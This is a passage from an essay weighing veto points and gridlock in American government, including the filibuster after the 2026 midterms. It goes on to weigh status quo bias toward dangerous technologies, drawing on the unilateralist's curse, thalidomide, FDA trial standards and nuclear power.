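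The best-known alternative explanation is wealth. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that no democracy richer than Argentina in 1975 had collapsed between 1950 and 1990. Hungary was richer than that in 2010, so wealth is not a complete protection. But the end of Orbán's rule supports Posner and Vermeule in another way, because voters, rather than a veto player, removed him. He controlled nearly every institution that might have checked him, yet he lost an election with 79% turnout and conceded quickly.

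South Korea is harder to explain by public opinion alone. Yoon was unpopular, but that gave nobody the legal authority to end martial law that night. The Assembly's vote obliged the cabinet to lift it and gave soldiers a lawful reason to go home. Public opinion and veto points therefore worked together, and probably neither would have been enough alone.

The claim that the United States has never known dictatorship also depends on whether state governments count. The political scientist Robert Mickey describes the southern states before the 1960s as authoritarian enclaves, where one party ruled and most Black citizens could not vote. National veto points did not prevent this, and one of them, the filibuster, helped to preserve it.

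Posner and Vermeule's complaint about lost reforms is serious, but whether it outweighs the protection a check gives against dictatorship depends on very small probabilities. Suppose a dictatorship would do 500 times as much harm as a typical reform does good, and a particular check reduces the risk of one from 0.4% a year to 0.2%. The check is then worth having if it blocks fewer than one typical reform a year on average. But the difference between one dictatorship in 250 years and one in 500 is far too small to detect in a single country's history.

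## Do paralysis and political decay defeat the defense?

Even if a single check that lowers the risk of dictatorship is worth one lost reform a year, a system full of checks may block far more reforms. Francis Fukuyama thinks the United States has become such a system, which he calls a vetocracy. He argues against it in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), an essay for The American Interest.

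Fukuyama blames other conditions as well as the checks. The two parties have moved far apart while staying about equally popular, so each can block the other and neither can govern alone. Party leaders cannot control how individual members vote, so organised interests can press many committees and members for exemptions. Americans distrust executive agencies, so they give courts and Congress work that civil servants do in other countries. In the 1970s, for example, the Port of Oakland began planning to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. The Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency and several other federal and Californian agencies had to approve, and opponents challenged one plan after another in court. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original cost estimate.

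Fukuyama uses "decay" to mean that an institution stops working and that people who profit from it, or who cannot imagine an alternative, prevent its repair. Agencies with little freedom perform badly, voters conclude that agencies cannot be trusted, and Congress restricts them further. In 2025 he told GZERO Media that the impulse toward authoritarian government comes partly from people who are "just fed up with all the rule-of-law constraints". That may be true of some voters, but strong leaders also win where there is little gridlock to resent. Hungary's single-chamber parliament could act quickly when voters gave Orbán his majority in 2010.

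### Are the vetoes to blame, or the parties?

The political scientist Lisa Miller argues in Boston Review (2025) that defenders of checks and balances worry about what governments do to people and forget what happens when governments fail to act. She also argues that they promise to protect minorities without saying which ones. The richest one percent are a minority too, and they have far easier access than poor people to the politicians who stop bills.

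Health insurance is her main example. The United States is the only high-income country without universal coverage, although doctors and insurers have opposed reform in other countries too, as Immergut found in Europe. For much of the twentieth century, southern Democrats chaired the two committees that mattered most for health bills. They wanted to keep federal officials away from segregated hospitals, and the American Medical Association wanted to avoid national insurance, so many bills never reached a vote in either chamber. The reform Congress passed in 2010 kept private insurers and relied on the states to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Supreme Court then let states refuse, which left out many of the people Congress had meant to cover.

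Huq objects that the committees, the two chambers and judicial review all existed in the 1930s and 1960s, when Congress passed the New Deal and Great Society programmes. He argues that something else must have changed since, and points to polarisation and shifts in each party's coalition. Miller, in *Lisa Miller Replies*, answers that passing those programmes took extraordinary victories. Franklin Roosevelt won his elections by an average of 14.9 percentage points and Lyndon Johnson won by 22.6, and under both presidents Democrats held at least 57% of the seats in each chamber.

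An example suggests that both are right. Suppose again that policy runs from 0 to 10 and that the existing policy is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale.

| Who decides | Parties' ideal points | Existing policies that nobody can change | Change in policy when power changes hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning party alone | 4.5 and 5.5 | 0% | 1 step |
| Both parties must agree | 4.5 and 5.5 | 10% | none |
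| The winning party alone | 2 and 8 | 0% | 6 steps |
| Both parties must agree | 2 and 8 | 60% | none |

Veto points and polarisation together lock 60% of possible policies in place. Veto points cause little gridlock when the parties' positions are close, and polarisation causes none if the winning party can govern alone. Huq is therefore right that veto points cannot explain why Congress works worse than it did, since they have hardly changed, but removing them could still end the gridlock.

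The last column shows the effect of removing veto points. With parties at 2 and 8, policy would jump six steps at each change of government, which is the instability Madison feared. Fukuyama cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's finding that most Americans are more moderate than their politicians. If the parties took turns governing alone, a voter at 5 would always be three steps from the policy in force. If policy were stuck at a random point between 2 and 8, that voter would be 1.5 steps away on average. Moderate voters may do better under gridlock than under either party.

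Some deadlock also reflects disagreement that no constitution would remove. In *The Check and Balances Are Working as Intended*, a reply to Fukuyama, Heller attributes American paralysis over public debt to ideology. Britain's Parliament has few veto points, yet in 2019 the House of Commons three times rejected the government's agreement on leaving the European Union and voted down every alternative members proposed. But an election that December produced a majority, and Britain left the following month. Where one majority decides, an election can settle a dispute that might last for decades in the United States.

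Critics of checks and balances also need to say which ones they would remove. Miller (2026) points out that an elected president is only one form of the separation of powers, which is only one form of checks and balances. A country could therefore drop some checks and keep others, and she suggests, for example, a Senate that can delay bills but not veto them. Huq objects that she gives no general way to tell an essential check from a dispensable one. He would keep congressional investigations and the courts' power to stop unlawful arrests, neither of which blocks legislation that a majority wants. Moyn, in *Samuel Moyn Responds*, doubts that attacking checks will achieve much unless the people in office want to do what majorities ask.

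### Laws that change by staying the same

The moderate voter in the example gains from gridlock only if a stuck policy keeps the same effects. Those effects often change, because a veto preserves only a law's wording, as McGann noted. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls such changes "policy drift".

The federal minimum wage, for example, last rose in 2009, to $7.25 an hour. By 2025 prices had risen by about half, so the same wage bought about a third less. Members of Congress who wanted a lower minimum needed only to block increases, without proposing a cut.

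Veto players can stop a drift if it goes far enough to bother all of them. Suppose the minimum wage is $10 in today's money, and one party wants $15 while the other wants $8. They cannot agree on a change. Once inflation has reduced its value to $7, both want to raise it, though the second party will accept nothing above $9. But if the second party wants no minimum wage at all, it will block every increase, and inflation will move the wage closer to that party's goal each year.

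Drift makes it harder to defend vetoes as a way of preserving the status quo, because the state of affairs changes even when nobody decides anything and the law stays the same. A party that gains from the drift can get a large change in policy without winning anyone's consent.

Drift does not always favor the same side. Until 1985, inflation raised Americans' taxes without a vote by pushing them into higher brackets than Congress had intended. Congress stopped this by linking the brackets to prices, as it had already done for Social Security pensions in the 1970s. Legislators can write such adjustments into the law only for changes they foresee. States can also act where Congress does not, and 30 of them have set a minimum wage above the federal one, but workers in the other 20 depend on Congress.

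### Every precaution has its own risks

In *The Constitution of Risk* (2014), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, co-author of *Tyrannophobia*, turns these complaints into a general objection. He treats constitutions as devices for managing political risks, much as a safety regulator manages the risks of medicines or power stations. A regulator who bans a drug because of its side effects should also count the patients who die without it. Vermeule thinks people who defend a check on government often make the mistake of considering only one danger.

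In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, a chapter of the same book, Vermeule explains that a precaution can fail in several ways. It may have no effect, as Madison said of parchment barriers. It may increase some other danger, or even the one it was meant to prevent. Hamilton made the last two arguments against people who wanted to forbid a standing army in peacetime. He argued that an undefended country might lose its property and liberty to an invader. He also argued that if fear of a national army led the states to reject the Constitution, they would become rivals, each would raise its own army, and their executives would grow more powerful.

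Vermeule concludes that the best constitution allows some abuse of power, because a government too weak to abuse its powers would also be too weak to stop abuses by others. Applied to veto points, his argument is that gridlock may make the public demand, or at least accept, a dictator who can remove the obstacles. In the earlier example, a check that cut the yearly risk of dictatorship from 0.4% to 0.2% justified losing up to one reform a year. If frustration with the check added 0.1 percentage points to the risk, the check would justify losing only half a reform a year. If it added 0.2 points, the check would be worthless even if it blocked no good reforms.

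Nobody knows how large that effect is. Vermeule calls the comparative evidence uncertain, and it is largely the same evidence that Linz and Cheibub disagree about. In one of Vermeule's examples, a federal appeals court in 2013 limited the president's power to fill posts while the Senate was in recess. The ruling protected the Senate from the president, but because 41 senators could then block a nominee, it also helped a minority keep offices empty. He warned that a frustrated public might let a president claim much greater powers of appointment. Instead, pressure from the ruling led Senate Democrats to remove another veto point later that year by abolishing the 60-vote requirement for most nominees.

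The legal scholar Jonathan Turley objects, in *A Fox in the Hedges*, that Vermeule never says how much weight each risk deserves, so a judge or official could reach almost any result by weighing them. Turley thinks the growth of presidential power threatens the existence of the constitutional system, and so cannot be traded off against delays in filling posts. He also thinks something is lost when a value such as deliberation becomes one more risk to manage.

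Turley is right that the method cannot settle whether to keep a particular veto, and Vermeule says he does not aim to settle such questions. But the method does rule out the common argument that a veto must be worth having because tyranny is terrible. If both action and inaction could lead to tyranny, we cannot choose between them by pointing out how terrible tyranny is.

### Do constrained governments bring growth?

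The best-known historical study suggests that countries with more veto points grow faster, which would count against the claim that veto points cause decay. In 1989 the economist Douglass North and Barry Weingast examined England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which made the Crown depend on Parliament for money. A king who can seize property or refuse to repay a loan has trouble borrowing, because lenders do not believe his promises. Once Parliament could stop him, lenders had more reason to trust the government. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

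This qualifies Fukuyama's argument, since a government that gave up some power became able to do more. But with only one country's history, we can't separate the effect of the constitution from the effects of everything else that happened. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars.

*The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (Henisz 2000) looked for a similar effect across countries. Its index of political constraints combines the number of independent branches that hold a veto with the distribution of preferences across and within them, so two chambers that want the same thing constrain a government less than two that disagree. The *POLCON_2005 Codebook* (Henisz 2015) describes a later version of the index as an estimate of how far a change in one actor's preferences could change policy.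 In the 2000 study, countries with tighter constraints grew faster, and the relationship was statistically significant under all three estimation methods.

A significant average effect does not mean that every additional veto helps. Suppose the veto players' ideal points and the status quo all fall at random on a line. Two players can agree on some change two thirds of the time, three half the time, four 40% of the time and five a third of the time. The second veto player therefore reduces the chance that change is possible by 33 percentage points, and the fifth by only 7. Evidence that growth improves when a ruler first needs someone else's consent does little to establish whether the United States, which already has many veto players, gains from the filibuster.

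The kind of constraint a study measures also matters. Gary Cox and Weingast (2018), whom *Executive Constraints* places in the same line of research, focus on legislatures that can hold a ruler to account. A legislature can do that by majority vote, without giving any minority of its members a veto. *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* examines countries that had been forced to devalue their currencies, and finds that recovery was more robustly associated with the breadth of a leader's accountability than with obstacles to policy change. Accountability may thus explain some of the benefit that other studies attribute to vetoes.

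Veto players can sometimes produce more reform. Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky (2010) studied countries that had abandoned communism, where well-connected people could profit if the government freed some prices and controlled others. They could, for instance, buy oil cheaply at home and sell it abroad at the world price. Suppose a government likes partial reform best, full reform second and no reform least, while a second veto player likes full reform best but prefers no reform to partial reform. Acting alone, the government chooses partial reform. If it needs the other player's consent, it can get only full reform or none, so it chooses full reform. Gehlbach and Malesky found that the record of post-communist reform fitted this reasoning.

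Blocking a half measure can also leave people with nothing. In the 1970s, President Nixon supported a plan to extend health coverage. The American Medical Association opposed it, and so did some powerful Democrats and unions, who thought it did not go far enough. Congress passed no comparable reform until 2010. Holding out for a stronger plan fails when another veto player is content with no reform.

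Evidence on inequality is less favourable to veto points. Alfred Stepan and Juan Linz (2011) compared 23 long-established democracies and counted the elected bodies that could block change in each. The United States was the only country with four, and it was also the most unequal. This is consistent with the view that vetoes stop governments from responding when markets widen the gap between rich and poor. But one extreme case has a large influence on a comparison of 23 countries. Britain, with one veto player, is more unequal than Switzerland, which has three in their count. The United States also had the same four in 1970, when it was much more equal than it is now.

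None of these correlations can show what would happen if a country added or removed a veto point. Rulers may be easier to keep in check in rich countries, and powerful groups in unequal countries may insist on a veto. Constitutions also rarely change, and when they do, it is usually during upheavals that change much else, so researchers can seldom compare the same country with and without a particular veto. Growth is also an incomplete measure, because an economy can grow while the government neglects the problems Miller describes.

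### The filibuster after the 2026 midterms

The next Congress will test the complaint about paralysis. From January 2027 the Democratic caucus will have 56 senators and an estimated 259 of the 435 representatives, according to *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026). These majorities are close to the 57% that Miller mentions when discussing the New Deal, but this time the president belongs to the other party. If everyone votes, Democrats need 4 Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they need 11 Republicans in the Senate (for a total of 67 votes) and 31 in the House (for a total of 290).

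Defenders say this forces the parties to agree. The columnist Rich Lowry argues that the filibuster produces bipartisan compromise and stops temporary majorities from making major changes, according to RealClearPolitics' *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026). Sarah Binder, who studies legislative gridlock, gives some support to the claim about compromise. She told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might win a dozen or more, because so few senators are in the middle.

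A supermajority rule does not always have this effect. In December 2009 Democrats ended debate on their health bill with exactly 60 votes, all from their own caucus, after making concessions to one another. Miller also asks why a group that benefits from the status quo would seek a compromise when it can block change. The rule gives the minority little reason to bargain unless both sides want to leave the status quo, as when a budget is about to expire.

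The filibuster has recently frustrated both parties. When Trump wanted Republican senators to abolish it for his voter ID bill, their leader, John Thune, said he did not have the votes. Democrats who regard that bill as an attack on voting rights have to weigh the benefit of the filibuster stopping it against what they will lose to the filibuster in 2027.

Democrats could change the rule without Republican help through the so-called nuclear option, which sets a new Senate precedent by simple majority. They would need 51 votes because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them, so they can lose five members. Independent Voter News counts at least four who publicly oppose outright abolition: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. More limited changes seem to have wider support.

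| Proposal | Votes needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the filibuster | 51 | A simple majority could end debate on any bill |
| Create exceptions | 51 | A simple majority could end debate on chosen subjects, such as voting rights |
| Require a talking filibuster | 51 | Opponents would have to keep speaking to hold up a bill |
| Merkley and Daines's package | 67 | The 60-vote rule would remain, with less debate after a filibuster ends and an easier route for bipartisan bills |

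The talking filibuster would bring the Senate closest to the brake that Madison described. Senators eventually tire, so the rule would turn a lasting veto into something more like a suspensive one. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to his colleagues that "extended debate is different than blocking legislation while sitting at home" (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). But on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he would change the rule. In January 2022, Schumer tried to require a talking filibuster for voting rights bills but won only 48 votes.

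Other veto points in the Senate would remain after any of these changes. Van Hollen also complained that the majority leader can keep a bipartisan bill from reaching a vote (Stevenson, 2026, *Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader*). The leader alone can then stop a bill that 60 senators would support.

Binder doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster now, because Trump could still veto their bills and a future Republican Senate could pass its own by simple majority. Tomasky (2026) argues in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster* that the right time is when a Democratic Senate faces a Republican president. Buchanan and Tullock's theory suggests a reason to agree with him. Neither party knows who will control Congress and the presidency in 2029, so senators today have less reason to choose a rule because it favours their side.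 But the same uncertainty makes a cautious senator want to keep a veto as insurance, and Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, calls a change in the rule "a double-edged sword".

### Where blocked decisions go

Policy can change even after the Senate blocks a bill. In December 2010 the House passed the DREAM Act, which offered legal status to many immigrants who had come to the country illegally as children. In the Senate 55 members voted to end debate, five too few, and the bill died. In 2012 President Obama's administration began to shield many of the same people from deportation without a new law. President Trump's administration tried to end that protection in 2017, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the administration had not properly justified its decision. The filibuster moved the decision from Congress to two presidents and the Supreme Court instead of keeping the old policy in place,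 and it left these immigrants with a protection that any new administration might withdraw.

The vetoes that stop a law can also protect an executive order. Suppose policy is at 4, the president wants 8, most senators want 3, and 34 senators want 7 or more. Congress will not pass a bill to raise policy to 7. But if an old statute lets the president set the policy by order, an order at 7 will survive, because the president will veto any bill to lower it and the 34 senators will refuse to override the veto. The president therefore needs only a third of one chamber to protect the order, but would need a majority of both chambers, and often 60 senators, to pass a law.

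This route works only if courts accept that the old statute allows the order. Vermeule quotes the political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell, who argue that judges can almost always find some support for a president in the "zillions of statutes already on the books". But judges sometimes refuse, as the Supreme Court did in 2026 when it ruled against Trump's tariffs. Either way, judges decide a question that Congress could have settled by writing a clearer law. They have decided more of these questions themselves since 2024, when the Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

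Congress has also deliberately sent work to the courts. According to Fukuyama, it passed civil rights and environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s but gave agencies little power to enforce them, relying on private lawsuits instead. Such cases rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. He thinks judges are badly placed to weigh a policy's costs against its benefits, and voters cannot remove them if they get it wrong. Yet people whom Congress ignored have also gained from going to court. In 1954, when southern senators could still block any civil rights law, the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools.

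Presidents and ministers also make rules in countries with few veto points. British ministers issue far more regulations each year than Parliament passes acts. But a majority in the Commons can bring down a government that misuses its powers, and Congress has no such remedy short of impeachment. Democrats will be able to use the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate vote by simple majority to cancel an agency's rule. The president must still sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto, and the act does not cover tariffs or national emergencies.

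This shift of power damages the defense of veto points more than the loss of good laws does. Hamilton accepted that a veto would stop some good laws, and a defender today can too. But if a blocked decision passes to the president, the veto neither keeps things as they are nor divides power, and the defender loses the benefits that were supposed to justify losing good laws. The objection is strongest against vetoes inside Congress, such as the filibuster, and much weaker against those that restrain the president directly, such as a court's power to suspend an order.

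To reverse the shift, Congress would have to pass laws that take powers back over the objection of the president who holds them. Philip Wallach, who studies the balance between the two branches, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to do this no longer look inconceivable. Such a coalition would need at least 11 Republican senators to vote against a president of their own party.

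## When does a bias toward the status quo help with dangerous technologies?

Dangerous technologies differ from laws in two ways that strengthen the case for a veto. A legislature can repeal a bad law, but nobody can recall an escaped virus or a published weapon design. Releasing a dangerous technology may also take only one laboratory, company or government, whereas passing a law usually takes a majority.

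### When anyone can act alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what can go wrong when any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and each must decide whether to publish the method. All five want what is best for the world, and publishing would do more harm than good. If each misjudges this with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the method gets out 41% of the time. If all five had to consent, the chance of publication would be only 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

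When each laboratory can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and having more laboratories makes it more likely that at least one is far too optimistic. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

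Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. Suppose publishing would do good, perhaps by helping vaccine developers, and each of five veto holders independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks publication. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, may reflect differing judgements of the common good as well as national interests.

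| Laboratories that must agree | Harmful release happens | Good release fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote prevents most errors of both kinds. If half of all proposals are good, requiring four approvals instead of three is worthwhile when a harmful release does more than 9 times as much harm as a good one does good. Requiring all five is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 729 times as great as the good. Unanimity may therefore suit a method for making a pandemic virus, but it would be far too strict for most inventions.

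Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone or to block something alone. They can share their evidence, hold a vote, or ask themselves why nobody else has acted. This last step resembles the reasoning of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, who consider what the others must have thought if their own vote is decisive. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore argues that the curse affects agents who do not allow for it, rather than all agents, as is commonly believed.

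Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause worked like a suspensive veto, lasting until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

The strongest evidence against restraint comes from people who acted alone and did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness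 improved them. A leaked document also can't spread through a population and kill people, so Ellsberg's success is little help in deciding whether to publish a method for making a virus.

### How to tell caution from habit

People often prefer what they already have, whatever it is. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of those with the cheaper, unreliable service preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of each group chose the service that the other group had.

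Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity and reducing it would both be bad should explain why the present level is the best one. The same test applies to vetoes. For instance, a person who opposes both stricter and looser rules for approving medicines needs a reason to think that today's rules are about right.

There can be good reasons to prefer the status quo. Change itself may be expensive, as it would be if the United States adopted the metric system, or it may risk a loss much larger than any likely gain. Bostrom and Ord accept the second reason only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains, since an uncertain change may also turn out better than anyone predicted.

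They add a second test that takes these reasons into account. Suppose a poison in the water slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset it with a safe, permanent gene therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so intelligence will rise above its original level. If nobody would add more poison to prevent the rise, the higher level is probably better, and the therapy would have been worthwhile even without the poison.

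Both tests need a quantity that can go up or down. They work well for the strictness of a safety rule or the number of reactors in a country. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a particular virus, because that act has no obvious opposite. They are also less decisive about very large changes.

### Planning for the worst case

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any risky activity until its supporters prove it safe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, call this bad policy because the prohibition may do more harm than the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower version in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which argues for precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible.

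He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Suppose a technology would save 1,000 lives but has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100 million people. It will almost certainly do no harm, yet it would kill 10,000 people on average, ten times as many as it saves. Second, politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only much later.

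Sunstein's third reason is that officials sometimes cannot estimate the probabilities at all. He argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that they may then need the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, this rule would forbid the technology even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, which would mean only 0.1 deaths on average. The rule is therefore hard to defend when officials have reasonable estimates.

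It also gives little guidance when both options could end in catastrophe. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so forbidding it could also lead to disaster. They make the same reply to people who treat extinction as an infinite loss that outweighs every finite benefit.

Defenders of precaution answer that there are not always risks on both sides. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to avoid drilling for oil at sea, and describes saving energy as having no appreciable risk. Sunstein's approach also has critics who want more protection from ordinary hazards. A review of one of his earlier books in the Jesuit magazine *America* objects that his response to the public's supposed irrationality is paternalistic and undercuts human rights.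 Villagers have good reason to want a veto over a factory that poisons them, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

### Thalidomide, and the drugs that came late

Drug approval offers the best evidence on both kinds of error. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law allowed the company to start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept returning the application as incomplete. After reading a report of nerve damage in patients, she also asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17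 cases in the United States, where doctors had handed out samples.

Kelsey's delay worked because decisive information arrived in the meantime from countries that had not waited. If every country had been as careful, the children harmed there would have been spared, but discovering the danger would have required better tests.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and that patients lost more by missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. Other countries also produced fewer new drugs in those years, so the law probably explains only part of the fall.

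A regulator has a personal reason to fear approving something harmful more than blocking something useful. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers report the victims of a bad drug, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". A publication from the Mercatus Center also attributes excessive caution to fear of blame, and says that the FDA has come to demand certainty. Gratton and Morelli's veto player has the same motive, and blocks good reforms because voters never see what those reforms would have done. This motive explains why a regulator might be too strict, but it doesn't establish how strict a good regulator would be.

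*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates how strict drug trials should be to do patients the least harm overall. The usual standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. The paper estimates that the least harmful chance is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. On these figures, the FDA is far too strict about drugs for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient about drugs for prostate cancer.

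Montazerhodjat and Lo describe the method in an earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). They rated the severity of each disease from 0 to 1 by combining deaths with years of disability, and rated the side effects of a typical treatment at 0.07 on the same scale. They also counted the harm that a trial does to its participants and to people waiting for the result. In their model, adding 1,000 patients to each half of a trial of an effective drug does 4% as much harm as rejecting the drug.

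| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

On this scale, denying an effective drug to someone with pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm as giving them a useless one with side effects. A regulator who has seen the trial should therefore approve the drug if it has more than about a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58%.

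These figures depend on several simplifications. The severity score for prostate cancer is an average that includes many mild cases, so a patient with an advanced tumour might reasonably want a looser standard. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects and an even chance of working. If only one drug in ten worked, the best level for a pancreatic cancer trial of the same size would fall from about 28% to between 8% and 9%. That is still more than three times the usual 2.5%, which supports a looser standard, but looser rules could weaken this case by attracting less promising drugs.

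Regulators have moved only part of the way. The FDA offers faster reviews for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical standard in its published descriptions of them. In recent guidance, the FDA accepts Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the agency proposes still bases trial design on the chance of approving an ineffective drug.

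### What blocking nuclear power costs

A veto on a dangerous technology can cause harm when the alternative is also dangerous, as with nuclear power. In the 1980s, a company finished building the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, New York, for about $6 billion. The surrounding county had decided that residents could not evacuate safely in an accident, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The state's governor supported the county. In 1989 the company agreed to close the plant, which never sold electricity commercially, and the company's customers paid much of the cost.

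The county's concern was serious, since Long Island has few ways out. But people still needed electricity, and burning coal, oil or gas for it causes air pollution that kills people every year. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution from the closures was killing about 1,100 people a year. These deaths are as hard to see as those in FEE's graveyard, because nobody can say which patients would have lived without the extra pollution.

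Winter and Bullock think removing regulatory barriers to nuclear power could have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Any such estimate depends on how many reactors companies would have built under looser rules, which nobody can observe. Nuclear power also has a good safety record partly because it is strictly regulated. This supports requiring reactors to be safe, but it is a much weaker argument for closing safe reactors while coal plants keep running.

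Nuclear weapons call for a different answer than reactors, though both rely on the same physics. Winter and Bullock observe that even people who oppose most regulation would not let private citizens buy nuclear bombs. A reactor accident can be terrible, but a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and bombs do little to replace anything as harmful as coal.

### Bulldozers and vetoes

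In *The bulldozer vs vetocracy political axis* (2021), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, divides such cases by contrasting Fukuyama's vetocracy with a "bulldozer" system, which lets one actor do something important and risky without permission. He separates this distinction from the usual question about the size of government. A state or a private organisation can fail either by doing bad things or by preventing good ones.

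One rule he suggests is to protect basic institutions with many vetoes and give people more freedom to act without permission in what they build on top of them. The core rules of a blockchain, for example, should be hard to change because thousands of people rely on them. Someone who writes a program that runs on the blockchain should be able to change it quickly. If the program fails, its users lose something, but the blockchain survives. For nuclear power, a similar arrangement might combine a safety standard that is hard to weaken with quick permission for any reactor that meets it.

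The rule works only if one project's failure doesn't damage everything else. A new app or a small housing development usually meets that condition. A laboratory working on a dangerous virus is also only one project among thousands, but an accident there could harm people everywhere. How far the harm from a mistake could spread is therefore a better guide to where vetoes belong than whether something is an institution or a project.

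### Five conditions

A bias toward the status quo is most useful with a dangerous technology when five conditions hold:

1. A mistaken release would do harm that is both irreversible and much larger than the benefit of a good release.
2. The reviewers judge independently. If all five in the laboratory example relied on the same misleading study, requiring unanimity would still let a harmful release through 10% of the time.
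3. Waiting will bring information that could change the decision, which is what gives the delay its option value.
4. The status quo is tolerable while people wait.
5. No rival will simply proceed.

The cases above meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Thalidomide in 1960 | A new drug for pancreatic cancer | Publishing how to make a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, irreversible harm | Yes | Small compared with the disease | Yes |
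| Independent reviewers | Kelsey resisted the company's pressure | Depends on the regulator | Only if laboratories don't copy one another |
| Information arrives | Yes, from abroad | Yes, but many patients die first | Depends on further research |
| Tolerable status quo | Yes, other sedatives existed | No | Usually, unless the method is needed for a vaccine |
| No rival proceeds | The FDA controlled sales in its own market | Same | Only if every laboratory agrees |

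The fifth condition is the hardest for one country to meet alone. The FDA could protect most Americans from thalidomide while other countries sold it, but a virus released abroad would cross the border. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research.

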